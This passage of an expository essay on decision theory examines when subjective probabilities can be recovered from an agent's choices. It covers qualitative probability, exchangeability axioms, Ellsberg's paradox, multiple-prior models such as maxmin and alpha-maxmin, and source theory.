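$$P(E)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{k(E,n)}{n}.$$

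For an event with a credence of 0.618, the count is 6 out of 10, then 61 out of 100, then 618 out of 1,000. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Sven Neth, 2023) compares this to measuring the area of a figure by laying finer and finer grids over it and counting squares.

This gives a probability that fits every bet. To show that it also applies to acts with many outcomes, take two acts with the same distribution over outcomes. Under P4\*, swapping the payoffs of two equally likely disjoint events never changes how the agent values an act. We can turn the first act into the second through a series of such swaps, splitting events into smaller ones where necessary. The agent is indifferent at every step, so it is indifferent between the two acts.

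### An ordering that fits no probability

It is tempting to think that the ruler only adds precision, and that an additive ordering must come from some probability. De Finetti conjectured as much. The kind of ordering he had in mind is a qualitative probability, a ranking of events with these properties:

- It is complete and transitive.
- No event is less likely than the impossible event or more likely than the certain one.
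- The certain event is more likely than the impossible one.
- If G is disjoint from E and F, then E is more likely than F exactly when "E or G" is more likely than "F or G".

In 1959, the mathematicians Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a qualitative probability on five states that no probability measure fits. Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, give four comparisons from it that already rule out a measure:

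| Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|
| 1 or 4 | 2, 3 or 5 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 or 5 |
| 2 or 5 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose a probability did fit. The left column would then add up to the probabilities of states 1 and 4 once each and those of states 2, 3 and 5 twice each. The right column would have the same total. But every entry on the left is smaller than its neighbour on the right, so the left total would also have to be smaller, which is a contradiction.

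To construct an agent with these preferences, we give states 1 to 5 the weights 2, 6, 1, 10 and 5, which sum to 24, and rank events by total weight. The two events in each row of the table then tie, at 12, 7, 11 and 6. No other disjoint events tie, apart from the impossible event with itself. We then break each tie in the direction shown, and break it the same way when the same extra states are added to both events. The resulting ranking has all four properties. Each of the agent's choices between bets looks reasonable, and an observer who checked only additivity would find nothing wrong.

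So with finitely many states the observer has to check more than additivity. Kraft and his colleagues added an infinite set of "cancellation" conditions that, together with de Finetti's, are necessary and sufficient for a probability, as Conder and Slinko recount in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*. Caradonna and Chambers turn the problem into a search for cycles. They write each event as a list of ones and zeros, one for each state, and allow the same list of whole numbers to be added to both sides of any comparison. A qualitative probability fits some measure exactly when no chain of these comparisons leads from a list back to itself.

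### An ordering that fits too many

The example agent has the opposite problem. Its ranking of events fits a probability, but it fits a great many of them. Here are all eight events that A, B and C can form:

| Event | Price of a bet on it | Probability under (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Probability under (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
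| A | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B or C | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A or C | 0.52 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A or B | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A, B or C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both sets of probabilities put the events in the same order. So does any set that gives A a probability of 0.5, B a probability between 0.25 and 0.5, and C the rest. Of the three, only A's probability is determined, because the agent is indifferent between A and "B or C", and these are equally probable only if A has a probability of 0.5.

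The prices don't identify the credences either. They fit credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with the curve $w(p)=0.1+0.6p$, but they also fit credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with a curve that gives 0.22 at 0.1, 0.28 at 0.4, 0.40 at 0.5, 0.52 at 0.6 and 0.58 at 0.9. The second curve has an odd shape, but it always rises. Each event has the same weight under both combinations of credences and curve, so a rank-dependent agent with either one makes the same choice between any two acts on A, B and C, however many outcomes they have. The observer therefore can't learn from these choices whether the agent's credence in B is 0.3 or 0.4.

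The ten coin tosses that served as a scale for the expected-utility maximiser would mislead the observer here. The example agent takes the coin's chances at face value but discounts its own estimates. It prefers the bet on A to a bet on any 409 of the 1,024 sequences but prefers a bet on 410 of them to the bet on A, so the observer would wrongly infer that its credence in A is 40%. Machina and Schmeidler use a randomising device in *Bayes Without Bernoulli* to give a simpler derivation without expected utility, but no derivation of this kind can work for an agent that treats the device differently from everything else.

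The observer needs a finer division of the same uncertainty. Suppose the agent can also bet on ten smaller events that it finds equally likely and discounts in the same way. Five of these events make up A, three make up B and two make up C. The agent will then be indifferent between the bet on B and a bet on three of the five parts of A. That indifference is consistent with a credence of 0.3 in B but not 0.4.

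### Doing without continuity

The Machina–Schmeidler theorem doesn't cover the example agent, however many states there are, because the agent violates P6. The agent prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0. P6 therefore requires a division of the states fine enough that the agent would keep this preference if the second act paid 100 on any one part of the division. But the agent gives every possible event a weight above 0.1, so the changed act is worth more than 10 however unlikely that part is. The violation comes from the agent's attitude to small chances and has nothing to do with whether it has credences, so we would not expect it to stop us from finding them.

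Chew and Sagi (2005), in *Event Exchangeability*, whose paper appeared in final form in 2006, avoid the problem by starting from swaps instead of bets. Two disjoint events are exchangeable if swapping their outcomes in any act leaves the agent indifferent. Chew and Sagi's three axioms are about this relation:

- Of any two disjoint events, one contains a part that is exchangeable with the other.
- If E and F are exchangeable, and G is a possible event disjoint from both, then no part of F is exchangeable with "E or G".
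- No infinite sequence of disjoint, possible events exists in which each is exchangeable with the next.

Given complete and transitive preferences that aren't indifferent between everything, these axioms hold exactly when there is a unique probability of the right kind. It gives two disjoint events the same value exactly when they are exchangeable, and the agent is indifferent between any two acts with the same distribution over outcomes. The example agent satisfies the axioms if its events can be divided finely enough. An agent that ranks acts by their average payoff and breaks ties in favour of the smaller variance also violates P6 but satisfies these axioms. The observer doesn't need to know which of two prizes the agent prefers, which helps when nobody has established a language model's tastes.

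The first axiom is restrictive when events can't be divided. If A, B and C are the only possibilities, no part of A is exchangeable with B, so the axiom fails. More generally, the axiom requires all indivisible events to be equally likely.

Exchangeability is also hard to establish in practice, because the observer would have to try every pair of outcomes and every payoff outside the two events. However many swaps succeed, a later failure could still show that the events are not exchangeable. In 1954 the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes remarked of earlier theories that "no one can ever compare an infinite list of alternatives".

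Chew, Sagi and Wang (2021), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Subjective Probability*, quote that remark and offer a version for finitely many states. In one of their examples, a ball from an urn may be purple, red, orange or teal, and the agent treats three pairs of events as exchangeable:

- "purple or red" and orange
- "purple or orange" and teal
- "purple or teal" and "red or orange"

The first two pairs imply that orange is as probable as purple and red combined, and that teal's probability equals red's plus twice purple's. Substituting these into the third pair shows that red is twice as likely as purple. The only probabilities that fit are therefore 0.1 for purple, 0.2 for red, 0.3 for orange and 0.4 for teal. Four states are enough here because this agent happens to have three useful indifferences. The example agent has only one, between A and "B or C".

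A unique probability may still fail to govern the agent's choices. Chew and colleagues describe six states with probabilities of 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 twenty-fourths and two acts:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | $x$ | $y$ | $y$ | $z$ | $z$ | $x$ |
| $g$ | $y$ | $z$ | $x$ | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |

Both acts pay $x$ with probability 8/24, $y$ with probability 7/24 and $z$ with probability 9/24. But no series of swaps between exchangeable events turns one act into the other, so the agent may prefer $f$ to $g$ without violating any of the axioms used to identify the probability. Such a preference would be a sign that the agent values outcomes differently in different states. Chew and colleagues need an extra axiom to rule it out, though they show that the problem can't arise with fewer than six states.

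### A mother with no better prize

Grant (1995), in *Subjective Probability without Monotonicity*, relaxes P3 instead. His example, as Chew and Sagi retell it, is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. If the first child gets it with probability $p$, the mother values the arrangement at $p(1-p)$. She values a fair coin flip most, at 0.25, and giving the treat outright to either child at 0.

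The mother reasons with probabilities, but an observer can't offer her a bet, because neither outcome is better than the other. Grant replaces P3 with either of two weaker conditions. Under one of them, if replacing $y$ with $x$ on a whole event improves an act, then replacing it on any non-negligible part of the event also improves the act. The mother satisfies this condition because, if moving some chance to the first child helps, moving only part of that chance helps too.

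However, she violates Chew and Sagi's second axiom. Let E, F and G have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. She is indifferent to swapping the children between E and F, and also between "E or G" and F, because 0.6 and 0.4 give her the same value. Chew and Sagi reply that the violation arises because there are only two outcomes. If she could also give the treat to nobody, she would no longer be indifferent between an event and its complement. Their axioms are weaker than Grant's when the outcomes are rich enough, because he still requires a form of continuity.

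### Restricting the axioms to some events or some acts

Kopylov keeps axioms close to Machina and Schmeidler's but applies them only to a chosen class of events. The class must contain the certain event and the complement of each of its members. If it contains all the cells of some finite partition of the states, it must also contain any union of those cells. It needn't contain the overlap of two of its members. For example, if 100 balls are each black, green, red or yellow, and the agent knows only that 60 are black or green and that 60 are black or yellow, it knows the probability of each of these two events but not of black.

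When the restricted axioms hold, there is a unique probability on the class, and the agent's choices between acts that depend only on events in the class are probabilistically sophisticated. Its other choices can follow any rule. The observer can even define the class from the agent's own preferences. However, the observer learns nothing about events outside the class, and the class must still be infinite to satisfy the restricted version of P6.

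Neth restricts the acts instead and keeps all the events. He makes assumptions only about bets with two prizes, one better than the other:

- **Outcome Independence** is P4.
- **Non-Degeneracy** is P5.
- **Restricted Ordering** makes preferences between bets with the same two prizes complete and transitive.
- **Certain Prize** requires the agent to like the better prize for certain at least as much as any bet, and any bet at least as much as the worse prize for certain.
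- **Alternative Prize** requires that the agent's strict preference between bets on E and F stays the same when both bets also pay the good prize on some event disjoint from E and F.
- **Event Richness** is a version of P6 for bets. If the agent prefers a bet on E to a bet on F, the states can be divided finely enough that it still does when F gains any one cell.

Together, the six axioms give a unique probability that fits every bet. The example agent satisfies them if its events are rich enough, since its jump at small chances doesn't affect how it ranks bets. An agent can satisfy the axioms and still choose plainly worse options. Neth mentions an experiment in which most subjects preferred a 10% chance of \$12, a 5% chance of \$90 and an 85% chance of \$96 to a 5% chance of \$12, a 5% chance of \$14 and a 90% chance of \$96. The second option gives at least as good a chance of reaching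 any given amount, and a better chance of reaching some. Machina and Schmeidler's theorem rules out this preference, but Neth's axioms allow it. They also allow an agent to have no preference between most complicated acts.

In exchange, the observer learns nothing about how the agent uses its probability outside simple bets. Sarin and Wakker (2000) give the missing condition in *Cumulative dominance and probabilistic sophistication*. An agent satisfies it if it weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ whenever, for every outcome, it considers $f$ at least as likely as $g$ to pay at least that much, and strictly prefers $f$ if any of these comparisons is strict. An agent meets this condition and has a probability that fits all its bets if and only if it is probabilistically sophisticated in the sense that includes respect for better chances. The condition alone doesn't guarantee such a probability, because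 rank-dependent agents also satisfy it, including those whose weights, like the second agent's, fit no probability.

Certain Prize excludes people who enjoy gambling enough to prefer a risky bet to its own top prize. They may well have credences, but Neth concedes that his method can't measure them. He likewise sees Event Richness as a condition for measuring a precise probability, not for having beliefs about which events are more likely. But additivity comes from Alternative Prize, and Neth's first five axioms are necessary and sufficient for the ranking of events to be a qualitative probability. The second agent prefers A to B but "B or C" to "A or C", which violates Alternative Prize, so adding more states or finer bets would never produce a probability that fits its choices.

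## What can be recovered when no single probability fits?

Many people choose as the second agent does. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes situations in which reasonable people neither follow Savage's axioms nor wish to. Ellsberg thought that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from these people's choices, even approximately, although the choices are deliberate and orderly.

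### Ellsberg's urns

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion the person doesn't know. One ball comes out, and these bets are on offer:

| Bet on | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | \$100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | \$100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | \$100 | 0 | \$100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | \$100 | \$100 |

The usual choices are red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Suppose that a probability $P$ lies behind them.

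1. The choice of red over black requires $P(\text{red})>P(\text{black})$.
2. The other choice requires $P(\text{black or yellow})>P(\text{red or yellow})$.
3. By additivity, this means $P(\text{black})+P(\text{yellow})>P(\text{red})+P(\text{yellow})$.
4. Subtracting $P(\text{yellow})$ leaves $P(\text{black})>P(\text{red})$, which contradicts line 1.

Aversion to risk can't explain the choices, because every bet has the same two prizes.

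The choices violate P4\*. In both pairs of bets, one bet pays \$100 on red and the other pays \$100 on black. Only the payoff on yellow changes, from nothing in the first pair to \$100 in the second. The choices don't violate P4, because the two prizes, \$0 and \$100, are the same throughout.

Ellsberg's other example has two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer the known urn either way. To fit these choices, the probabilities of drawing red and black from the unknown urn would each have to be less than 1/2, but they must sum to 1.

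P4\* fails here too. Suppose you draw a ball from each urn. A bet on red from the known urn and a bet on red from the unknown urn pay differently only when the balls don't match, and the same is true of the two bets on black. Someone who prefers the known urn for red would rather have the prize on "known red, unknown black" than on "known black, unknown red". If they also prefer the known urn for black, their preference between these two outcomes reverses when the bets are on black, even though only the payoffs for matching balls have changed.

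### An agent that makes these choices

A maxmin agent with linear utility might have a set of priors containing every measure that gives red a probability of 1/3, black a probability from 1/4 to 5/12, and yellow the remainder. For a bet that returns one unit if an event occurs, the agent will pay at most the lowest probability that any measure in the set gives that event.

| Event | Lowest probability (price) | Highest probability |
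|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Yellow | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 7/12 | 3/4 |
| Red or black | 7/12 | 3/4 |

The agent prefers red to black, at 1/3 against 1/4, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", at 2/3 against 7/12.

We can also describe the same agent as valuing each act at three quarters of its expected value when all colours are equally likely, plus one quarter of its expected value under the worst possible mix of black and yellow. This is close to Ellsberg's account of people who don't expect the worst but act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests.

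### Willingness to bet

The prices in the table are the agent's weighting function. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) shows that choices uniquely determine this function for a large class of agents, including maxmin, alpha-maxmin and Choquet agents. The observer can therefore recover how willing such an agent is to bet on each event.

However, people's willingness to bet on an event can differ from how likely they think it is. Ghirardato and colleagues cite an experiment by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky with 90 pedestrians in Berkeley. On average, the pedestrians would pay a total of about \$41 for two opposite bets on the temperature in San Francisco, but only about \$25 for two opposite bets on Istanbul, each with a \$100 prize. Because the two bets on each city were opposites, the pedestrians can't have thought both Istanbul bets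 were less likely to win than their San Francisco counterparts.

A pair of opposite bets reveals more than either bet alone. The urn agent pays 1/4 to bet on black and 7/12 to bet against it. From these prices, an observer can infer that black's lowest probability is 1/4 and its highest is 5/12 (one minus 7/12), but only if the observer knows that the agent uses maxmin.

### Preferences that no hedge reverses

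Ghirardato and colleagues look instead for the part of an agent's preferences that hedging doesn't affect. They say an agent unambiguously prefers $f$ to $g$ if it weakly prefers $f$ mixed with $h$ to $g$ mixed with $h$ in the same proportion, for every act $h$ and every proportion.

The urn agent's preference for red over black fails this test. Mixing each bet half and half with a bet on yellow turns the red bet into half of a bet on "red or yellow", worth 7/24, and the black bet into half of a bet on "black or yellow", worth 8/24. The agent now prefers the black mixture, because the bet on yellow hedges the bet on black but not the bet on red.

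Whatever survives every such test has a simple structure. There is a unique closed and convex set of priors $\mathcal C$ such that the agent unambiguously prefers $f$ to $g$ exactly when

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))\ \ge\ \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))\quad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal C.$$

For a maxmin agent, $\mathcal C$ is the set of probabilities it started with. The urn agent unambiguously prefers a bet on black to any sure payment up to 1/4, and unambiguously prefers any sure payment of 5/12 or more to the bet. For payments between these two thresholds, some hedge reverses its preference. The observer can therefore infer that the agent's probabilities for black range from 1/4 to 5/12.

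In a 1996 talk, the economist Klaus Nehring suggested that the largest part of a preference that satisfies independence shows how much ambiguity an agent perceives. Applied to bets, this idea gives a partial likelihood relation, in which one event is at least as likely as another only if every prior in the set agrees. *Subjective multi-prior probability* (Alon and Lehrer, 2012) gives axioms for such relations. For the urn agent, any two colours together are more likely than any one colour, but no single colour is more likely than another and no pair is more likely than another pair. The relation doesn't rank red against black, so adding yellow to both can't reverse a ranking.

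### Unambiguous events

Another approach is to look for events on which the agent does behave as if it had a probability. In *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, Epstein and Zhang (2001) derive both these events and their probabilities from preferences.

The test for whether an event T is unambiguous compares two acts. One pays different prizes on two disjoint parts of T, and the other swaps those prizes. Both pay the same constant amount outside T. T is unambiguous if changing that constant never reverses the preference between them, and if the complement of T passes the same test.

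The event "red or yellow" fails the test because the urn agent's preference between red and yellow depends on what black pays. If black pays nothing, the agent would rather have the prize on red than on yellow. If black also pays the prize, the agent would rather have it on yellow, because it values "black or yellow" more than "red or black". "Black or yellow" passes because the agent is always indifferent to swapping black and yellow. Red also passes, so the test identifies exactly the events whose probabilities the agent knows.

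The test doesn't always work. Amarante and Filiz (2004), in *Ambiguous Events and Maxmin Expected Utility*, describe a counterexample of Nehring's, which we can adapt to the weather. A maxmin agent's priors put the probability of rain anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, but every prior splits that probability equally between heavy and light rain. The agent never cares if the prizes for heavy and light rain are swapped, whatever dry weather pays, so rain passes the test. But the agent will pay only 0.4 to bet on rain and 0.4 to bet against it.

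Ghirardato and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an event is unambiguous only if all priors in $\mathcal C$ give it the same probability. Rain does not meet this definition. Nehring's comment, *Is it Possible to Define Subjective Probabilities in Purely Behavioral Terms?*, shows that well-behaved preferences can produce Ellsberg's paradox on events that Epstein and Zhang classify as unambiguous, even when there are many such events. Nehring suspects that any strictly behavioural definition has similar limits.

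### A wide set or a strong attitude?

So far we have assumed that the urn agent judges acts only by their worst case. If it may instead follow alpha-maxmin, different combinations of caution and uncertainty can fit the same choices, as we saw earlier.

On this urn, the expected utility of any act has the form $a+bp$, where $p$ is the probability of black and $a$ and $b$ depend on the payoffs. Let $p$ range over an interval with midpoint $m$ and half-width $r$. An alpha-maxmin agent then values the act at

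$$V=a+bm-(2\alpha-1)\,r\,|b|.$$

The attitude $\alpha$ and the half-width $r$ appear only in the product $(2\alpha-1)r$. Halving one factor and doubling the other changes no choice between any two acts on the urn. Each agent in this table has a midpoint of 1/3 and a product of 1/12:

| Probability of black | $\alpha$ | Bet on black | Bet on "red or yellow" | Bet on black once yellow is ruled out |
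|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 to 5/12 | 1 | 1/4 | 7/12 | 0.43 |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 7/12 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 2/3 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 7/12 | 0.25 |

The last agent considers every mix of black and yellow possible and is only mildly cautious, while the first considers a much narrower range possible and is as cautious as it can be. In *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU*, Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020) work out in general which combinations of set and attitude lead to the same choices. The choices still show whether $\alpha$ is above or below 1/2, and each possible $\alpha$ goes with only one set.

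All three agents give red a probability of exactly 1/3 and consider "black or yellow" more likely than red. But only the first two consider "red or yellow" at least as likely as black under every prior, so even the partial likelihood relation depends on which agent the observer is studying.

Unambiguous preference doesn't solve this problem. It depends only on choices, so it gives all three agents the same interval, from 1/4 to 5/12, and the most extreme attitude. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011), in *The [alpha]-MEU model*, prove that with finitely many states, an alpha-maxmin agent satisfies Ghirardato and colleagues' axioms for the alpha-maxmin rule only if $\alpha$ is 0 or 1.

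We constructed the example agent with precise credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with 0.5 in A, but its choices can also be read as giving A a range of probabilities. For a Choquet agent with finitely many states, $\mathcal C$ consists of all mixtures of the weights it uses under the different rankings of outcomes. In the example, this puts the probability of A between 0.30 and 0.60. The alpha-maxmin version, which makes the same choices, had a range from 0.30 to 0.70.

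Observing choices after new evidence can help distinguish agents whose earlier choices were the same. The last column of the table shows what each agent will pay for a bet on black after learning that the ball isn't yellow, if it updates every prior by Bayes' rule and keeps the same $\alpha$. The prices now differ. Frick and colleagues consider this a defect of the alpha-maxmin model, because identical preferences can lead to different ones after the same news. An observer can use the difference to tell the agents apart, but only if the assumptions about updating are right, and Frick and colleagues allow $\alpha$ to change with the information. *Second-Order Representations* (Evren, 2024) reaches a similar result for agents with probabilities over priors. Several such beliefs can fit an agent's initial choices, but only one also fits its choices after news about the true distribution.

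The observer could also collect two rankings, one from the choices the agent makes when it has to choose and one from the comparisons it finds uncontroversial. Frick and colleagues show that, under their axioms, the two rankings together determine both the set and $\alpha$. They credit Igor Kopylov with the idea of eliciting the uncontroversial ranking by charging a small fee for the option to revise a choice later, since an agent that is sure of its preference shouldn't pay it.

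More sophisticated bets alone don't separate belief from attitude. In *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, Schmidt (2019) lets people split lottery tickets between an event and its complement at various odds. A maxmin agent splits them when the odds fall inside its interval of probabilities, so the splits reveal the interval. But all three agents in the table would split at the same odds, and Schmidt notes that his method can't distinguish belief from attitude for alpha-maxmin or Choquet agents.

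### When many priors collapse into one

A maxmin agent with several priors might still be probabilistically sophisticated, meaning that a single probability would fit its choices even though it didn't maximise expected utility. But Marinacci (2002), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Multiple Priors*, showed that if all the priors give even one event the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1, then a probabilistically sophisticated maxmin agent maximises expected utility.

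The result requires events that can be divided finely. An argument from Strzalecki (2011), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences*, shows why it holds. Let E be the event on which the priors agree, and let $q$ be the probability that governs the agent's choices.

1. Take any event F with $q(F)=q(E)$. The agent must value bets on and against F exactly as it values bets on and against E. For a maxmin agent these values reveal the lowest and highest probabilities in the set, so the priors agree on F as well.
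2. Take two small disjoint events with equal $q$, and add the same third event to each so that both unions have the same $q$ as E. Every prior gives the two unions equal probability, so it also gives the two small events equal probability.
3. Divide the states into $n$ events that are equally likely under $q$. By step 2, every prior gives each of them $1/n$. As $n$ grows, this forces every prior to equal $q$.

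If an observer knows that an agent uses maxmin and that all its priors assign probability 1/2 to heads on some coin, Marinacci's result implies that either the agent has only one prior, and so maximises expected utility, or no single probability fits its choices. The result also covers alpha-maxmin, except when $\alpha=1/2$.

Strzalecki restates the condition in terms of choices, requiring the independence axiom to hold for bets on at least one event. He also extends the result to variational preferences, a broader class in which the agent can take some priors more seriously than others.

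Without such an event, the collapse needn't happen. Buchak's chooser with $r(p)=p^2$ has a convex weighting function, so it is also a maxmin agent. Its set of priors contains every measure that gives each event at least the square of its probability. For an event of probability $p$, the priors range from $p^2$ to $2p-p^2$, and these bounds are equal only when $p$ is 0 or 1. This chooser is probabilistically sophisticated, uses maxmin and has the Allais preferences. *Probabilistically Sophisticated Multiple Priors* (Grant and Kajii, 2005) characterises all such agents. One family it describes puts some extra weight on the worst outcome and ignores a small chance of the best ones.

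Marinacci considers his condition mild because it requires only one unambiguous event. Grant and Kajii find this convincing only if we already know that the set of priors represents the ambiguity the agent perceives. Buchak's chooser supports their objection, because the priors in its set give heads on a fair coin probabilities from 1/4 to 3/4, although the chooser knows that the probability is 1/2.

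### Belief or behaviour?

That set clearly doesn't describe what the chooser believes about the coin. Whether the urn agent's set describes a belief is harder to decide.

Ghirardato and colleagues argue that $\mathcal C$ represents the ambiguity an agent perceives. If one agent's unambiguous preferences include all of another's, its $\mathcal C$ is contained in the other's, as we would expect if it feels better informed. They also point out that an expected-utility maximiser's probability for a state is the rate at which an act's value rises with the utility it yields in that state. For other agents this rate can change from act to act, and with finitely many states $\mathcal C$ consists of the resulting probability distributions and their mixtures.

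Everything in the representation is "revealed (or better, attributed)", so the set of priors may not match the ambiguity the agent perceives. An agent that notices ambiguity but ignores it when choosing is assigned a single prior. An agent that violates independence even when the chances are known is assigned a set that is too large, and correcting for this would require events that the observer already knows to be unambiguous. The published version, *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude* (2004), describes the set as a behavioural representation of ambiguity that the agent "may perceive".

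Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, thinks that sets of priors can be genuine beliefs, but that a representation theorem can't show this because formal inference from behaviour alone can only redescribe behaviour. The choices in Ellsberg's examples might come from different attitudes to risk for different kinds of uncertainty, with no set of priors behind them. Nehring therefore starts from the agent's own incomplete judgements. In his example, Blaise is deciding whether to lead a religious life and finds any probability of God's existence from 0 to 10% reasonable. With the payoffs Nehring assumes, the religious life is better if the probability is above 5% and worse if it is below. Blaise has this set of priors before he chooses anything, and it explains why he can't rank the two lives.

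An experiment gives some reason to doubt that Ellsberg choices come from sets of priors. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, let 27 people bet on white from an urn with 49 white balls out of 100, or on one colour, green or yellow, from an urn with an unknown mix of the two. Before seeing two draws from the unknown urn, participants had to say how they would bet after each possible result.

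After a mixed result (green then yellow, or yellow then green), a bet on white wins 49% of the time. Betting on green after one mixed result and yellow after the other wins exactly half the time, whatever the urn contains, because the two orders are equally likely. Choosing white after both is therefore inconsistent with every standard model of ambiguity aversion and with any set of priors that allows for both colours. But 17 people chose plans that bet on white after both mixed results, and 15 of them said they would also have bet on white without seeing any draws.

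The sample is small and the task is harder than Ellsberg's, so some of these people may have been confused. But if the same habit of avoiding the unknown urn causes both choices, an observer who fitted a set of priors to the simpler choice would get a precise-looking interval for a belief the person may not have.

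## Can probabilities be recovered one source of uncertainty at a time?

People who avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn usually don't mind which colour they bet on in either that urn or the known one. A probability of 1/2 for each colour therefore fits their choices within each urn. Chew and colleagues point out that it fails only when we put the two urns into one state space. Chew and Sagi (2008) built a theory on this pattern in *Small worlds*. A probability can fit an agent's choices among bets on one urn, or on one stock index, even if no probability fits its choices between bets on different urns or indices.

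Chew and Sagi call a self-contained group of comparable events a small world. It is more often called a source of uncertainty, which *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues, 2010) defines as a group of events that a common mechanism generates. Sources can differ in more than how much people know about them. In *Event Exchangeability*, Chew and Sagi imagine a choice between betting on the sixteenth decimal digit of √13 and betting on that of √14. A Hong Kong resident may prefer √13 whether the bet is on odd or even, because in Cantonese 13 sounds like "live for sure" and 14 like "die for sure". Differences in probability can hardly explain this preference, since the person would have to think that the digit of √13 is both more likely to be odd and more likely to be even than the digit of √14.

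### From probabilities to weights

Abdellaoui and colleagues call a source of uncertainty uniform if there is a probability measure $P$ on its events such that the agent judges acts that depend on this source alone only by their distributions over outcomes under $P$. This is probabilistic sophistication restricted to one source.

It gives the decision weights a simple form. We assume that the agent values a bet on $E$ at $W(E)u(x)+(1-W(E))u(y)$, as it does under most of the rules discussed so far.

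1. Take two events $E$ and $F$ from the source with $P(E)=P(F)$. Bets on them with the same prizes have the same distribution over outcomes, so the agent is indifferent between them.
2. The values of the bets differ by $[W(E)-W(F)]\,[u(x)-u(y)]$. This must be zero, and $x$ is better than $y$, so $W(E)=W(F)$.
3. All events in the source with probability $p$ therefore have the same weight, which we can call $w_S(p)$.

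Hence, for every event in the source,

$$W(E)=w_S(P(E)).$$

The curve $w_S$ is the source function. With ten states, a weighting function can give a different weight to each of the 1,022 events that are neither impossible nor certain, but in a uniform source, nine probabilities and the source function determine all of these weights.

The two urns can now have the same probabilities but different curves. Suppose an agent with linear utility does not discount the known urn, so that $w_K(0.5)=0.50$, but discounts the unknown urn as our example agent discounts its own estimates, so that $w_U(0.5)=0.40$. It will pay 0.50 for a bet on either colour from the known urn, but only 0.40 from the unknown one. These are Ellsberg's choices, even though the agent gives every colour a probability of 1/2.

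The difference between the urns could also lie in the agent's utility. Abdellaoui and Zank (2022), in *Source and rank-dependent utility*, develop a model that allows for both. For example, an agent whose utility is linear for the known urn and the square root of money for the unknown one would pay 0.50 and 0.25 for the same bets. But a more concave utility makes every bet on the unknown source less attractive, so it can't explain why the example agent pays too little for A and too much for C. Baillon and colleagues raise the same objection to models that attribute ambiguity attitudes to the outcomes. An observer who only wants the credences doesn't need to settle this dispute, since on either account the agent ranks bets within one source by their probabilities, as long as the two prizes stay the same.

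### The assumptions of source theory

Experimenters had fitted source functions to data for years without any axioms behind them. Source theory, which Baillon and colleagues published in *Management Science* in 2025, provides the axioms. It assumes that:

- the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and it values two-outcome bets by the formula above;
- there are at least three outcomes that it doesn't find equally good, and all of them are gains;
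- improving an outcome on any event the agent treats as possible makes the act better;
- better chances never make an act worse, a dominance condition close to Sarin and Wakker's;
- within each source, if one event contains another, there are events in between with every intermediate weight.

The last assumption rules out sources with finitely many events. It also rules out the example agent, which never gives an event a weight between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.7 and 1. To fix this, we can keep the agent's curve for credences from 0.05 to 0.95 and join the ends to 0 and 1 with steep straight lines. This doesn't change its prices for bets on A, B and C. From here on, we will use this version and assume that the agent can divide events as finely as necessary.

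### Preferring a source and being insensitive to it

An agent prefers the known source K to the unknown source U if, whenever it is indifferent between betting on any event $E$ from U and any event $F$ from K, it likes betting against $F$ at least as much as betting against $E$.

The example agent will pay 0.40 for a bet on A, the same as for a bet on a known 40% chance. It will also pay 0.40 for a bet against A, but 0.60 for a bet against the known 40% chance. So it prefers known chances, which source theory calls ambiguity aversion. The definition doesn't mention probabilities, so an observer can apply it before knowing whether the agent has any.

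Insensitivity requires three events from each source. Let $E_1,E_2,E_3$ divide up U and $F_1,F_2,F_3$ divide up K, and suppose the agent is indifferent

- between bets on $E_1$ and $F_1$, and
- between bets on "$E_1$ or $E_2$" and "$F_1$ or $F_2$".

Then $E_2$ and $F_2$ count equally when they have the middle outcome. The agent is more insensitive to U if $E_2$ counts at least as much as $F_2$ both when they have the best outcome and when they have the worst. In terms of bets, the agent likes a bet on $E_2$ at least as much as one on $F_2$, and likes a bet against $E_2$ no more than one against $F_2$.

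Let the example agent's three unknown events be C, B and A, in that order. The agent prices a bet on C at 0.22 and a bet on "B or C" at 0.40, so the known events matching C, B and A have chances of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.60.

| | Unknown event B | Known chance of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with the middle outcome | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Price of a bet on it | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Price of a bet against it | 0.52 | 0.82 |

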